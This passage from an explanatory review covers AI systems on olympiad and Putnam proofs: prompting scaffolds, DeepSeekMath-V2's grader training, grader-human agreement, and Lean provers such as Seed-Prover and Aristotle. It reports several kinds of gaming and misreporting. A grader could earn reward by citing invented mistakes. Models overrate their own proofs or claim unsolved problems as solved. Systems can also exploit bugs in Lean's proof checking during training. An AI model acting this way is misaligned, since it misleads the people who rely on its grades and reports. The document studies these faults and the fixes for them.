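Huang and Yang report that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problems 1 to 5 with this scaffold. They give its score as about 85.7%, which would be 36 points, although five complete proofs are worth 35. Since anyone could pay to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, the claim was also relevant to a prediction market about publicly accessible models.

In the first two versions of the paper, Gemini's prompts for two of the five problems included hints, suggesting mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. These are standard techniques, and Huang and Yang argue that the hints only reduced the computation needed. But somebody had to decide which technique to suggest, and Gemini had scored worse on these two problems than on any other except Problem 6 in the test by Balunovic and colleagues. The third version addressed this objection with solutions to both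 problems without hints, which took more computation. The fourth, from October 2025, added solutions without hints to all five problems by Grok 4 and GPT-5.

Huang and Yang compare their result with the 13 points that Gemini earned in the tournament test. The comparison favours the scaffold, because the tournament score is an average over four answers, whereas Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution. Their success shows that the system could find five proofs, but not how often a single run would succeed.

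The proofs are public, so anyone can check them, but unlike Google's, they were not marked by IMO coordinators. The best outside evidence comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a proof contest for university students that took place after the code was published. The MathArena team ran the code on it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd. Human experts marked the proofs, so the improvement in written proofs was real, however many attempts the IMO result took.

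Problem 6 defeated the scaffold with all three models. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlapping, so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. Gemini's answer was 4,048, which is 2 × 2025 − 2. Its proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left of the uncovered squares or entirely to their right. A 4 × 4 grid is enough to refute this. Here the letters mark tiles and the dots mark uncovered squares:

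```text
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Tile C lies to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in the next. Gemini's formula would require 6 tiles for this grid, but the tiling uses only 5. The false assumption seems plausible in a long argument, and a verifier that makes the same assumption is unlikely to produce this small counterexample.

### Training a better grader

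Huang and Yang changed only the prompts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training the model itself to grade proofs. The method addresses models' tendency to grade their own proofs too generously, which Petrov and colleagues found in spring 2025.

The team at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, collected 17,503 proof problems from online olympiad archives and had a model write solutions. Human experts scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The grader then read each problem and proof, without a reference solution, wrote down the faults it found and predicted the score. Its reward was

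1 − |predicted score − expert score|,

provided it followed the required format.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof fails because of its last step, a grader that gives it 0 while citing an imaginary mistake in the first line still earns full marks. To close the loophole, experts also scored the quality of the grader's criticisms, and the team trained a model to do the same. They call this meta-verification. The grader's reward became its accuracy multiplied by the quality of its criticisms. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. However, the meta-verifier itself produced those quality figures, so they aren't independent evidence that the criticisms improved.

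Next, the grader trained the writer. At first the writer simply received the grader's score for each proof. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score for it, and m is the quality of the writer's self-criticism. The rewards below are for m = 1, its maximum.

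| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer that has failed gets a higher reward if it says so. It can also raise its reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers. But s comes from the grader, so a wrong proof can receive the full 1.00 if the grader marks it as correct. As the writer improves, the grader soon has to improve too.

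Improving the grader requires newly scored proofs, but human scoring gets slower as the mistakes get subtler. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring, relying on the fact that confirming an alleged mistake is easier than finding one. The grader analyses each new proof many times. For every analysis that reports a fault, a vote among several meta-verifications decides whether the fault is real. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no faults, it gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or passes them to experts. This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with the experts'. If every analysis missed the same mistake, however, the proof would get a 1, and the next grader would be trained to accept the faulty argument.

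### What DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved

For the hardest problems, the finished model searches much more widely than Huang and Yang's scaffold. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of the criticisms it received, and writes a revision for every pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search ends after 16 rounds, or sooner if a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

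With this search the model solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO, for 35 points. It scored about 31 out of 42 on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student got 90. Human experts marked the final proofs. Every problem they judged fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model had usually identified the real flaws in its work. OpenAI's team had described the same behaviour on Problem 6, but this model came with a published explanation of how training can produce it.

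All three exams took place before the model came out, so it may have seen solutions during training. A later test avoided this problem. *MathArena*'s successor, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), reports that a newer DeepSeek model used the same search on the December 2025 Putnam. The contest's official jury, knowing that a machine had written the proofs, gave them 86%. That score would have put the model among the top three students.

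### How often model graders agree with people

An automatic grader can rank models well even if some of its individual grades are wrong. Google's *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares one with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The average scores that the grader and the experts gave each model correlated at 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. Google also used the grader to compare 170 internal models on the way to its IMO result. The paper still recommends that humans check individual grades. Errors in both directions cancel out in an average, but a system choosing which proof to submit relies on individual grades.

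*Beyond Benchmarks* gives a more detailed comparison for the 2026 USAMO. Three models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution.

| Writer of the proofs | After human review | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

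Gemini and Claude both overrated their own proofs by 11 or 12 percentage points, and Gemini overrated Claude's by 19. General leniency towards wrong proofs explains the table better than favouritism does, since leniency would make little difference to the grades for GPT-5.4's proofs, which contained few mistakes. As a grader, GPT-5.4 was almost exactly right, though its agreement with the reviewers may be slightly inflated because they were revising automated grades rather than marking from scratch.

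Grayzel's three judges agreed with the human pass or fail decision on 80% to 87% of solutions. They had a reference solution to compare with, and a judge that failed everything would have agreed on 66%. Accepting only solutions that all three judges passed raised the agreement to 88%, but people had failed about one in seven of the accepted solutions, and the rule rejected 22% of the solutions people had passed. On a smaller sample, the open model GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at a hundredth of the cost, so a developer can afford many checks, though extra checks are worth running only if they differ enough from one another.

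The least favourable results come from proofs designed to deceive. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They measured agreement on the 0 to 7 scale with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that penalizes large differences most. Two human experts reached 0.76, while no model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best model reached 0.53 without these aids, which a system would not have during an exam.

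Taking the most common of 16 grades improved agreement by only about 5% over a single grade. The grades were sampled at a low temperature, which kept them similar. Ospanov and colleagues got a larger improvement by having a model argue for every possible grade and then judge which argument was fairest, with extra attempts for the closest contenders. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. But their method compares each argument with a reference solution, so it can't help a model choose among its own proofs of a new problem.

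Forty-eight doctored proofs of six problems are a small and unusually hard test. A model's own failed drafts often contain cruder mistakes, which is one reason self-checking worked better for DeepSeek than these figures suggest. As models get better at writing proofs, their remaining mistakes should look more like the planted ones. Model-written proofs in research mathematics may already be close to that point. For *LemmaBench* (2026), expert mathematicians reviewed 44 model-written proofs of research-level lemmas, all of which a model judge had accepted, and confirmed between 67% and 83% of each model's proofs.

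## Formal systems after AlphaProof

Two formal systems also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, so a system could reach gold level that year without submitting proofs in prose. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered a Lean system called Seed-Prover at the organisers' invitation, but it finished its fifth proof after the deadline and was left with a silver-medal score. Harmonic, another company, ran its own Lean system, Aristotle, and relied on Lean instead of human markers to check the proofs. Both systems still did much of their reasoning in prose.

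Google DeepMind, which had the strongest formal results a year earlier, reported none for AlphaProof in 2025. Its July announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) mentioned AlphaProof only to contrast the new prose system with the previous year's method. In June, Patrick Massot had passed on a possible explanation in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a forum thread started by Jiang (2025). He said the AlphaProof team didn't want to compete because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. He added that this could be a bluff, so we can infer little from AlphaProof's absence about how it would have done.

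### What the formal systems did in July 2025

The IMO required ByteDance to submit its proofs by 18 July, which allowed about three days of computing. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research team, gives these results:

| Problem | Points | Search time | Length of the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (combinatorics) | 2 | Four more days after the contest | 4,000 lines |
| 2 (geometry) | 7 | 2 seconds | Proved outside Lean |
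| 3 (number theory) | 7 | 3 days | 2,000 lines |
| 4 (number theory) | 7 | 3 days | 4,000 lines |
| 5 (combinatorics and algebra) | 7 | 1 day | Not stated |
| 6 | 0 | Unsolved | None |

The total was 30 points, five short of gold. Luoxin Chen, Jinming Gu and colleagues (2025) claim five solved problems in the abstract of *Seed-Prover*, but their results table lists four solved during the contest and the fifth afterwards.

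The two points for Problem 1 are unusual, because Lean has no partial credit. The problem calls a line sunny if it isn't parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For each n ≥ 3, n different lines must cover all the points (a, b) with positive whole coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1. Contestants have to find how many of the lines can be sunny, and the answer is 0, 1 or 3. For n = 3 there are six points, and three sunny lines cover them: one through (1,1) and (2,2), one through (1,2) and (3,1), and one through (1,3) and (2,1). For a larger n, adding the lines x + y = 5, x + y = 6 and so on up to x + y = n + 1 covers the remaining points.

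The problem also requires a proof that no other number works, which is harder than finding these arrangements. ByteDance Seed writes that Seed-Prover had a "correct construction" by the deadline, so the two points were presumably for the arrangements. It doesn't explain how the markers arrived at that score, but someone must have read an unfinished attempt and decided how many points to give it. ByteDance Seed says it confirmed the total with the IMO committee. According to the project's code repository, ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the IMO did not score the later proof of Problem 1.

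Harmonic published its proofs of Problems 1 to 5 on 28 July. Its announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, argues that the proofs needed no human checking because a computer had verified them. Five complete proofs would be worth 35 points, enough for gold. The paper *Aristotle* reports that the model had more than 200 billion parameters and that many copies of the system ran in parallel. It gives no solving times, so we don't know whether the system came anywhere near the students' time limit.

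People translated the problem statements for both systems. Harmonic says that people did no formalization work for its system beyond translating the six statements. Myers (2025) points out in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five problems outside geometry asked for an answer as well as a proof. Both companies used a language model to suggest candidate answers, as Google DeepMind had done with AlphaProof.

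Kevin Buzzard had worried about this step before the exam, noting in Jiang's thread that a team can choose how to formalize a question and may try several versions until its system makes progress with one. He had suggested an official Lean translation to the organisers but received no reply. Myers then wrote his own versions and argued that companies which didn't share a common version would deserve criticism for evading comparison. Buzzard's objection matters most for ranking the systems. To decide whether a system solved a problem, a mathematician only has to compare one published Lean statement with the exam paper, which is far less work than reading a 4,000-line proof.

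### Building a proof from lemmas

AlphaProof chooses one tactic at a time, whereas Seed-Prover reasons at length in prose, writes a whole Lean proof and revises it using Lean's error messages. Seed-Prover has to begin with lemmas, smaller theorems that Lean can check separately, so a failed attempt can still leave some proved facts for the next one.

Revising proofs in response to error messages greatly reduced the number Seed-Prover had to write for Problem 2 of 2022. Without revision, it needed as many as 8,192 independent attempts. Its lightest setting, which makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one 8 to 16 times, solved the problem with at most 256 proofs. A run in this setting takes an hour or two. The medium setting also gives each difficult lemma its own rounds of revision, which was enough to solve Problem 5 of 2025.

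Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed the heavy setting, in which the system first makes roughly 5,000 guesses about the problem. For a problem about an unknown function, it might guess that the function is increasing or never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove every guess, and after a few days it has several thousand proved facts. It then ranks them and gives a few hundred to the prover. According to *Seed-Prover*, the facts it had rarely managed to prove were often crucial to the final proof. AlphaProof generates variants of a hard problem and retrains its network on them, whereas Seed-Prover uses the proved facts directly in the proof.

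Aristotle keeps a step-by-step tree search like AlphaProof's, but puts a language model in charge of planning:

1. The model writes a proof in prose.
2. It rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages.
4. The tree search tries to prove the lemmas, then uses them to attempt the theorem.
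5. If the theorem is still unproved, the model sees which lemmas succeeded and writes new ones. It can change its strategy or break the same argument into smaller pieces.

The tree search also uses prose. The network reasons in words before it chooses a step, and between Lean commands it writes comments that it can read later in the proof. Early in training, Harmonic had to force the network to write comments, but reinforcement learning later kept the network writing them without this requirement. Harmonic takes this as evidence that the comments help the search find proofs.

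Both companies use separate geometry programs modelled on AlphaGeometry. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry solved 43 of a set of 50 past IMO problems, one more than AlphaGeometry 2. Harmonic's Yuclid also works outside Lean, but Harmonic says its published collection contains Lean proofs of all five problems, so the company presumably converted the geometry proof to Lean.

### Repairing a proof of Problem 4

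Problem 4 of the 2025 Olympiad is about an infinite sequence of positive integers. Each term has at least three proper divisors, meaning divisors smaller than itself, and the sum of its three largest proper divisors is the next term. Contestants must find every possible first term. For example, if the first term is 72, the second is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. The three largest proper divisors of 78 also add up to 78 (39 + 26 + 13), so every later term is 78.

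One of Aristotle's prose drafts looked at a case in which the next term is smaller than the current one. It concluded that the sequence then becomes strictly decreasing, which is possible only if it eventually becomes constant. This is wrong twice. One drop doesn't guarantee another, and a strictly decreasing sequence can never be constant. The draft used "decreasing" for three different properties, which Lean keeps apart:

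```lean
∃ n, a (n + 1) < a n   -- the sequence drops at least once
∀ n, a (n + 1) ≤ a n   -- the sequence never rises
∀ n, a (n + 1) < a n   -- the sequence drops at every step
```

*Aristotle* reports that the system repaired the error while formalizing the proof, keeping the draft's main ideas and filling in the gaps. There is essentially only one argument for this problem, and its missing part is a proof that the drops continue. Suppose a term N is not a multiple of 6:

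- If N is odd, its three largest proper divisors add up to at most N/3 + N/5 + N/7, which is less than N. All three are odd, so the next term is odd too.
- If N is even but not a multiple of 3, the sum is at most N/2 + N/4 + N/5, which is 19N/20. Checking a few cases shows that the next term is again either odd or not a multiple of 3.

So once a term isn't a multiple of 6, no later term is either, and each later term is smaller than the one before. Positive integers can't decrease forever, so every term must be a multiple of 6. The rest of the solution tracks how the factors of 2 and 3 change, and shows that the possible first terms are 6 · 12ᵉ · m, where e is at least 0 and m is not divisible by 2 or 5.

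Each of these claims can be a lemma for the tree search. If the plan leaves out the claim that drops continue, Lean won't accept the proof of the final theorem, and the model can try again to supply the claim. A model grading the prose draft could easily miss the gap, because the draft's idea is right and the faulty sentence reads much like a correct one.

### Seed-Prover 1.5 and the Putnam

In December 2025 ByteDance published a faster system. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three models. One writes a prose proof, the second turns it into a Lean outline with unproved lemmas, and the third tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If the third model disproves a lemma, the outline goes back for revision. If it can do neither, the lemma goes through the same procedure, with its own prose proof and outline.

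The third model can send Lean one lemma at a time, search Mathlib and run Python code. Its training reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and −1 otherwise. During training its success rate rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10.

Seed-Prover 1.5 solved the same five problems from the 2025 IMO. Problem 2 took under a minute, Problem 5 an hour, Problem 3 five hours, Problem 4 eight hours and Problem 1 16.5 hours. Each problem used roughly as much computation as one Nvidia H20 chip performs in 20 days. ByteDance Seed's blog post *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) equates the five solutions with 35 points. Only Problems 2 and 5 would have counted under the students' time limit, for 14 points, though more chips might have shortened the other searches.

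The December 2025 Putnam is a cleaner test because it took place only weeks before the paper came out. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours, using up to 40 H20-days per problem. Eleven complete proofs would be worth about 92%, and the DeepSeek model that wrote prose proofs for the same contest scored 86%, so formal systems were no longer clearly behind. The comparison is rough, because Seed-Prover 1.5 started from Lean statements and the systems probably used different amounts of computation.

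*Seed-Prover 1.5* also compares formal systems on PutnamBench, a set of 660 past Putnam problems in Lean:

| System | Problems solved | Computation per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, medium setting | 50.4% | 18 H20-days |
| AlphaProof | 56.1% | 500 TPU-days |
| Hilbert | 70.0% | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Aleph Prover | 75.8% | 1,834 tool calls on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | 10 H20-days |

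Seed-Prover 1.5 solved far more problems than AlphaProof with what looks like much less computation. The table doesn't show that it used exactly 50 times less, because an H20 and a TPU are different chips. Longer searches kept helping, but with diminishing returns, as Seed-Prover 1.5 solved most of the problems in the first few hours and the last ones after more than two days.

Combinatorics remained a weakness. The first Seed-Prover had solved 72 of 85 past IMO algebra problems but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 48% of the combinatorics problems in CombiBench, up from 39%, although its developers found serious translation errors in that set. It solved 33% of the problems on a test at the level of PhD qualifying exams or harder.

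### How far the two routes have merged

Formal proof search and language-model reasoning have largely merged as ways of finding proofs. Hilbert pairs a general reasoning model with a specialised Lean prover, and ByteDance and Harmonic both came to use prose plans broken into lemmas. *Aristotle* calls this "convergent evolution". The Lean model in Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 359 PutnamBench problems by itself, compared with 580 for the full system. The full system also used more computation, so the 221 extra problems can't all be credited to the prose planner, though many of them probably can.

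ByteDance even does some of the checking in prose. When it trains the model that writes outlines, a language model judges whether each lemma is true, and one false lemma is enough to reject the outline. This took less computation than searching for a disproof in Lean. The judge can make mistakes, but accepting a false lemma can only waste time, since it can't be proved in Lean.

Larger language models also help provers like these, because a better model gives them better plans, although Daniel Selsam had expected larger models to favour systems that write proofs in prose. Language models and formal provers are also being combined outside contests. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) proves that a method for multiplying large numbers is correct. Aristotle wrote many of its Lean proofs, while GPT-5 found useful theorems in Mathlib and helped to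 structure the code.

Formal and prose systems now differ mainly in how they decide that a proof is finished. A prose system still depends on a grader that can make mistakes. A formal system uses checking software, so it can write thousands of bad proofs with no risk of submitting one, provided that the problem is formalized correctly and the software works.

### The remaining costs of using Lean

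In Jiang's thread, Myers warned that checking that a file contains a valid proof is more complicated than one might hope, and that AI systems can discover bugs in the checking procedure during training. Harmonic therefore runs each finished proof through Lean again as a separate file and inspects which axioms it uses. On the Putnam, Seed-Prover 1.5 did not use `native_decide`, a Lean command that its developers consider unsafe.

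Translation is a more common source of trouble, and experts make mistakes too. Aristotle found four false exercises in the Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook. One says that a function f has derivative L at x₀ exactly when, for every ε > 0, all x close enough to x₀ satisfy

|f(x) − f(x₀) − L(x − x₀)| < ε|x − x₀|.

At x = x₀ both sides are 0, so the inequality is false for every function. Replacing < with ≤ fixes it. Lean's conventions can also surprise a translator. For non-negative whole numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3.

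Such mistakes can create false successes on research problems. ByteDance ran Seed-Prover 1.5 on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and lists 15 that it solved. The paper *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes these as relatively simple. It also says that the system "solved" others only because a faulty translation had made them easier, and ByteDance left those off the list.

Some mathematics is still hard to state in Lean because Mathlib lacks the definitions. In Zheng's thread *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (2025), Buzzard wrote that Mathlib had only just made it possible to state the main result of his 30-year-old PhD thesis, and that stating its main intermediate results was still a long way off. These gaps matter less for the IMO, whose problems need little theory, though Myers's *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025) still listed geometry definitions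 to add.

These systems can also fail to formalize a research proof that people have already written. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a test in which Aristotle was given two research papers and the theorems to formalize. Aristotle worked for more than 40 hours on the first and left two gaps at the deepest steps, then spent more than 24 hours on the second without proving its single theorem. LeanMarathon, the newer system described in the paper, completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. Its developers ran this comparison themselves, but the finished files have no gaps.

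Files of that length are hard for people to learn from. ByteDance published prose versions of its IMO solutions to Problems 2 to 5, and the comments in Aristotle's proofs explain many of the steps. Lean checks neither the write-ups nor the comments, so a correct Lean proof can come with a wrong explanation.

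## What the medal scores measured

Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for Epoch AI, argued in August 2025 that the gold-level scores revealed little about new ability. He blamed bad luck with the exam. The five problems that OpenAI's and Google's models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. His argument starts from Evan Chen's MOHS ratings:

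| Problem | Field | MOHS rating | AI systems that had solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, Problem 1 | Combinatorics | 5 | Both gold-level models |
| IMO 2025, Problem 2 | Geometry | 20 | Both gold-level models |
| IMO 2025, Problem 3 | Number theory | 25 | Both gold-level models |
| IMO 2025, Problem 4 | Number theory | 15 | Both gold-level models |
| IMO 2025, Problem 5 | Algebra | 15 | Both gold-level models |
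| IMO 2025, Problem 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | None |
| USAMO 2025, Problem 2 | Algebra | 30 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, by May 2025 |
| IMO 2024, Problem 5 | Combinatorics | 35 | None |
| IMO 2024, Problem 6 | Algebra | 40 | AlphaProof, in July 2024 |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, with a difficulty rating of 50. The other five were rated 25 or below. Since 2000, only one other exam has had five or more problems rated that low, and only two other problems have been rated 50. A system that could only solve problems rated up to 25 would therefore have scored 35 points, the same as one that could solve problems rated up to 45.

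The same gap makes it impossible to tell from this exam whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof. The exam gave them no problem like the one rated 40 for difficulty that AlphaProof solved in 2024. Harmonic's Lean system, which also solved the five easier problems, had no chance to try one either.

Ratings made for students are a shaky basis for judging machines, however, so Burnham also read the problems and the models' proofs.

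### Problem 1: easy for people

In Problem 1, n lines cover a triangular array of points with n points along each side. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny, meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The following observation nearly solves the problem.

The border of the triangle contains 3n − 3 points. A line that doesn't run along a side covers at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n, which is too few when n ≥ 4. One of the lines must therefore run along a side, and that line isn't sunny. Removing it leaves a triangle with n − 1 points per side and n − 1 lines to cover it, with as many sunny lines as before. Repeating this reduces every case to n = 3, which has six points and is easy to check by hand.

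Chen's solution describes the removal of lines in one sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham suspects that the models can't recognize that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, and that extra thinking time let them find another method.

A rating of 5 is a poor guide to how hard Problem 1 was for machines. None of the public models that Balunovic and colleagues tested solved it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3, rated 25, in at least one of its four attempts. ByteDance's Lean system also finished Problem 1 last. The public models earned almost nothing on Problem 2 either. Burnham's claim that existing systems already worked at this level is well supported for Problems 3, 4 and 5, but less so for Problems 1 and 2. His best evidence for those two is Huang and Yang's scaffold, with which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all five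 problems without retraining. When Burnham wrote, nobody had independently verified that result, and two of the solutions still depended on hints.

### Problem 3: medium

Problem 3 was the hardest of the five by Chen's ratings. It concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers for which f(a) divides

bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

for every a and b. The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. The answer is 4, and a solver can reach it by substituting convenient numbers:

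1. Put a = b = n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ. For a prime p, this means that f(p) is 1 or a power of p.
2. Suppose f(p) > 1 for some odd prime p. Putting a = p shows that p divides b − f(b) for every b. If q is a prime and q − 1 is not a multiple of p, then f(q) can't be 1, so q divides b − f(b) too. There are infinitely many such primes, and only 0 is a multiple of them all, so f(b) = b for every b.
3. Otherwise f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. If an odd prime r divided f(n), putting a = n and b = r would make r a divisor of rⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2.
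4. Put a = n and b = 3. Then f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. If n is odd, step 1 forces f(n) = 1. If n is even, the largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest one that divides n, so f(n) ≤ 4n. For n = 4, for example, 3⁴ − 1 = 80 = 16 × 5.
5. The bound is the best possible. Let f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for every other even n. This function satisfies the condition, and f(4) = 4 × 4.

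This takes care and some knowledge of primes, but each substitution is natural to try and yields something useful. The models' proofs follow the same path with minor variations. Burnham describes the style of the five solved problems as "just do what's obvious", which language models had been good at for some time.

### Problem 6: brutal

Problem 6 is the one about tiling a 2025 × 2025 grid with one uncovered square in each row and column. The obvious answer is 4,048, but the true minimum is 2,112 tiles. A 9 × 9 grid shows where the saving comes from. As before, letters mark tiles and dots mark uncovered squares:

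```text
E E . F F F G G G
E E A A A . G G G
E E A A A B B B .
L . A A A B B B H
L C C C . B B B H
L C C C D D D . H
. C C C D D D I I
J J J . D D D I I
J J J K K K . I I
```

This tiling uses 12 tiles, compared with 16 for the obvious method. Inside are four 3 × 3 squares (A to D) in a slightly tilted pattern, with the uncovered squares in the gaps between them. Two smaller tiles run along each edge. Since 2025 = 45², the same pattern fits the exam's grid, with 44 × 44 = 1,936 large squares inside and 44 smaller tiles along each of the four edges, for a total of 2,112.

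Finding this pattern is easier than proving that no other arrangement of uncovered squares and tiles uses fewer tiles, which a full solution must also do. There are far too many arrangements to check case by case. One proof uses two sequences that the problem doesn't mention, the longest sequence of uncovered squares that moves down and to the right and the longest that moves down and to the left. If these contain a and b squares, a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres guarantees that ab ≥ 2025, so a + b is at least 90. The solver must then prove that every tiling needs at least 2025 + a + b − 3 tiles.

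Before the exam, Epoch AI had listed three things that make an IMO problem hard: abstraction (deriving general truths), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (the number of steps). Burnham thought Problem 6 required a lot of all three. Only six of the 630 contestants solved it completely. According to Marcus and Davis, 45 others got one point and ten got between two and five, which leaves 569 with zero points.

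Burnham infers that no language model found even the number 2,112, because the marking scheme that Balunovic and colleagues used gave a point for a tiling of the right size and no system earned partial credit. Burnham would have preferred a somewhat easier problem of the same kind, since failing a problem rated 50 for difficulty rules out only extremely rapid progress.

### Five proofs without a gap

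Burnham did concede that the gold-level models had achieved something real. They could submit only one solution per problem, and all five of their proofs were complete, although they were written in prose that no program could check.

This requires solving such problems reliably. A system that produces a valid proof 80% of the time completes five in a row only 33% of the time. To have an even chance of completing all five, it must succeed about 87% of the time. The two results overstate typical reliability a little, because a company whose model had failed could have kept the result private. But the improvement was large, since in spring the best public models were failing most USAMO problems while claiming to have solved them.

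Burnham thinks that this kind of reliability could matter in any field where people recognize good work but can't check it automatically. In the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter objected that proofs are a special case because they can, in principle, be checked easily by translating them into a formal language. Training might therefore have produced something like an internal proof checker, which wouldn't help judge an agent's behaviour in the real world. Nobody outside the companies can test this guess, but the objection shows why a medal in mathematics is weak evidence about tasks with no agreed standard of correctness.

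Marcus and Davis put more weight on the score itself. They compared it with the 13 points that the best public model had averaged on the same exam, and with the 28 points that Google's 2024 systems had needed days and human translators to get. "We can safely conclude that there has been significant progress," they wrote. The first comparison is stronger because both scores are for the same six problems. The second compares different exams, and sragavan99, who helped set the 2025 problems, warns that the IMO's content changes so much that comparing AI models a year apart is "essentially impossible".

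Burnham's distinction between reliability and ability can also hide progress. A system that solves a medium problem every time is far more useful than one that solves it once in thirty attempts. His forecast had given a language model very little chance of solving Problem 3 or 6, so the result was better than he expected, even if Problem 3 was unusually approachable.

A later test supports him on the main point. Google's IMO-ProofBench contains 60 proof problems, and its harder half consists of five six-problem exams, three of them newly written. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a leaderboard of published results, lists the gold-level Deep Think at 65.7% on the harder half and 89% on the easier half. On a 42-point exam, 65.7% is about 28 points, well short of the 35 it earned in July. The marking may have differed, but the most likely explanation is that the 2025 exam suited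 the model.

On either reading, the scores are little evidence of an ability to do research. Marcus and Davis mocked an OpenAI researcher for comparing the result to the moon landing, pointing out that the models had tied for 27th place in a contest for school students. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician whom Willison quotes, noted that contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles to AI doing such research.

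### How the year changes the medal

The cutoff changes from year to year, so the same score can earn different medals. By Epoch AI's count, four complete solutions, worth 28 points, were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025. In 2024, 28 points earned Google DeepMind's systems only silver.

The same ability can also produce very different scores. A system that could solve every problem rated 25 or below and nothing else would have scored 35 in 2025, enough for gold. In 2024, when only three problems had ratings that low, it would have scored 21, eight points short. A harder exam usually lowers the cutoff, but only as far as students find it harder. The cutoff was six points lower in 2024 than in 2025, while this system's score would have been fourteen points lower.

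The gold-level models' 35 points only just reached the cutoff in 2025, but would have cleared the 2026 cutoff of 29 by six.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2025, Alexander Wang, a contestant who had won three gold medals, was "50-50" on whether an AI system would get all 42 points the following year, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). The 2026 exam took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, and seven of the 666 students got full marks. Within about a week of the exam, two companies announced that their systems had also got full marks.

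One was Xiaohongshu, a Shanghai social media company also known as RedNote. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that its model, dots-note-3.0, was a test version and the lightest in a family of three. The company promised to make it open source "in the near future". The other was Huawei, whose system is called Celia.

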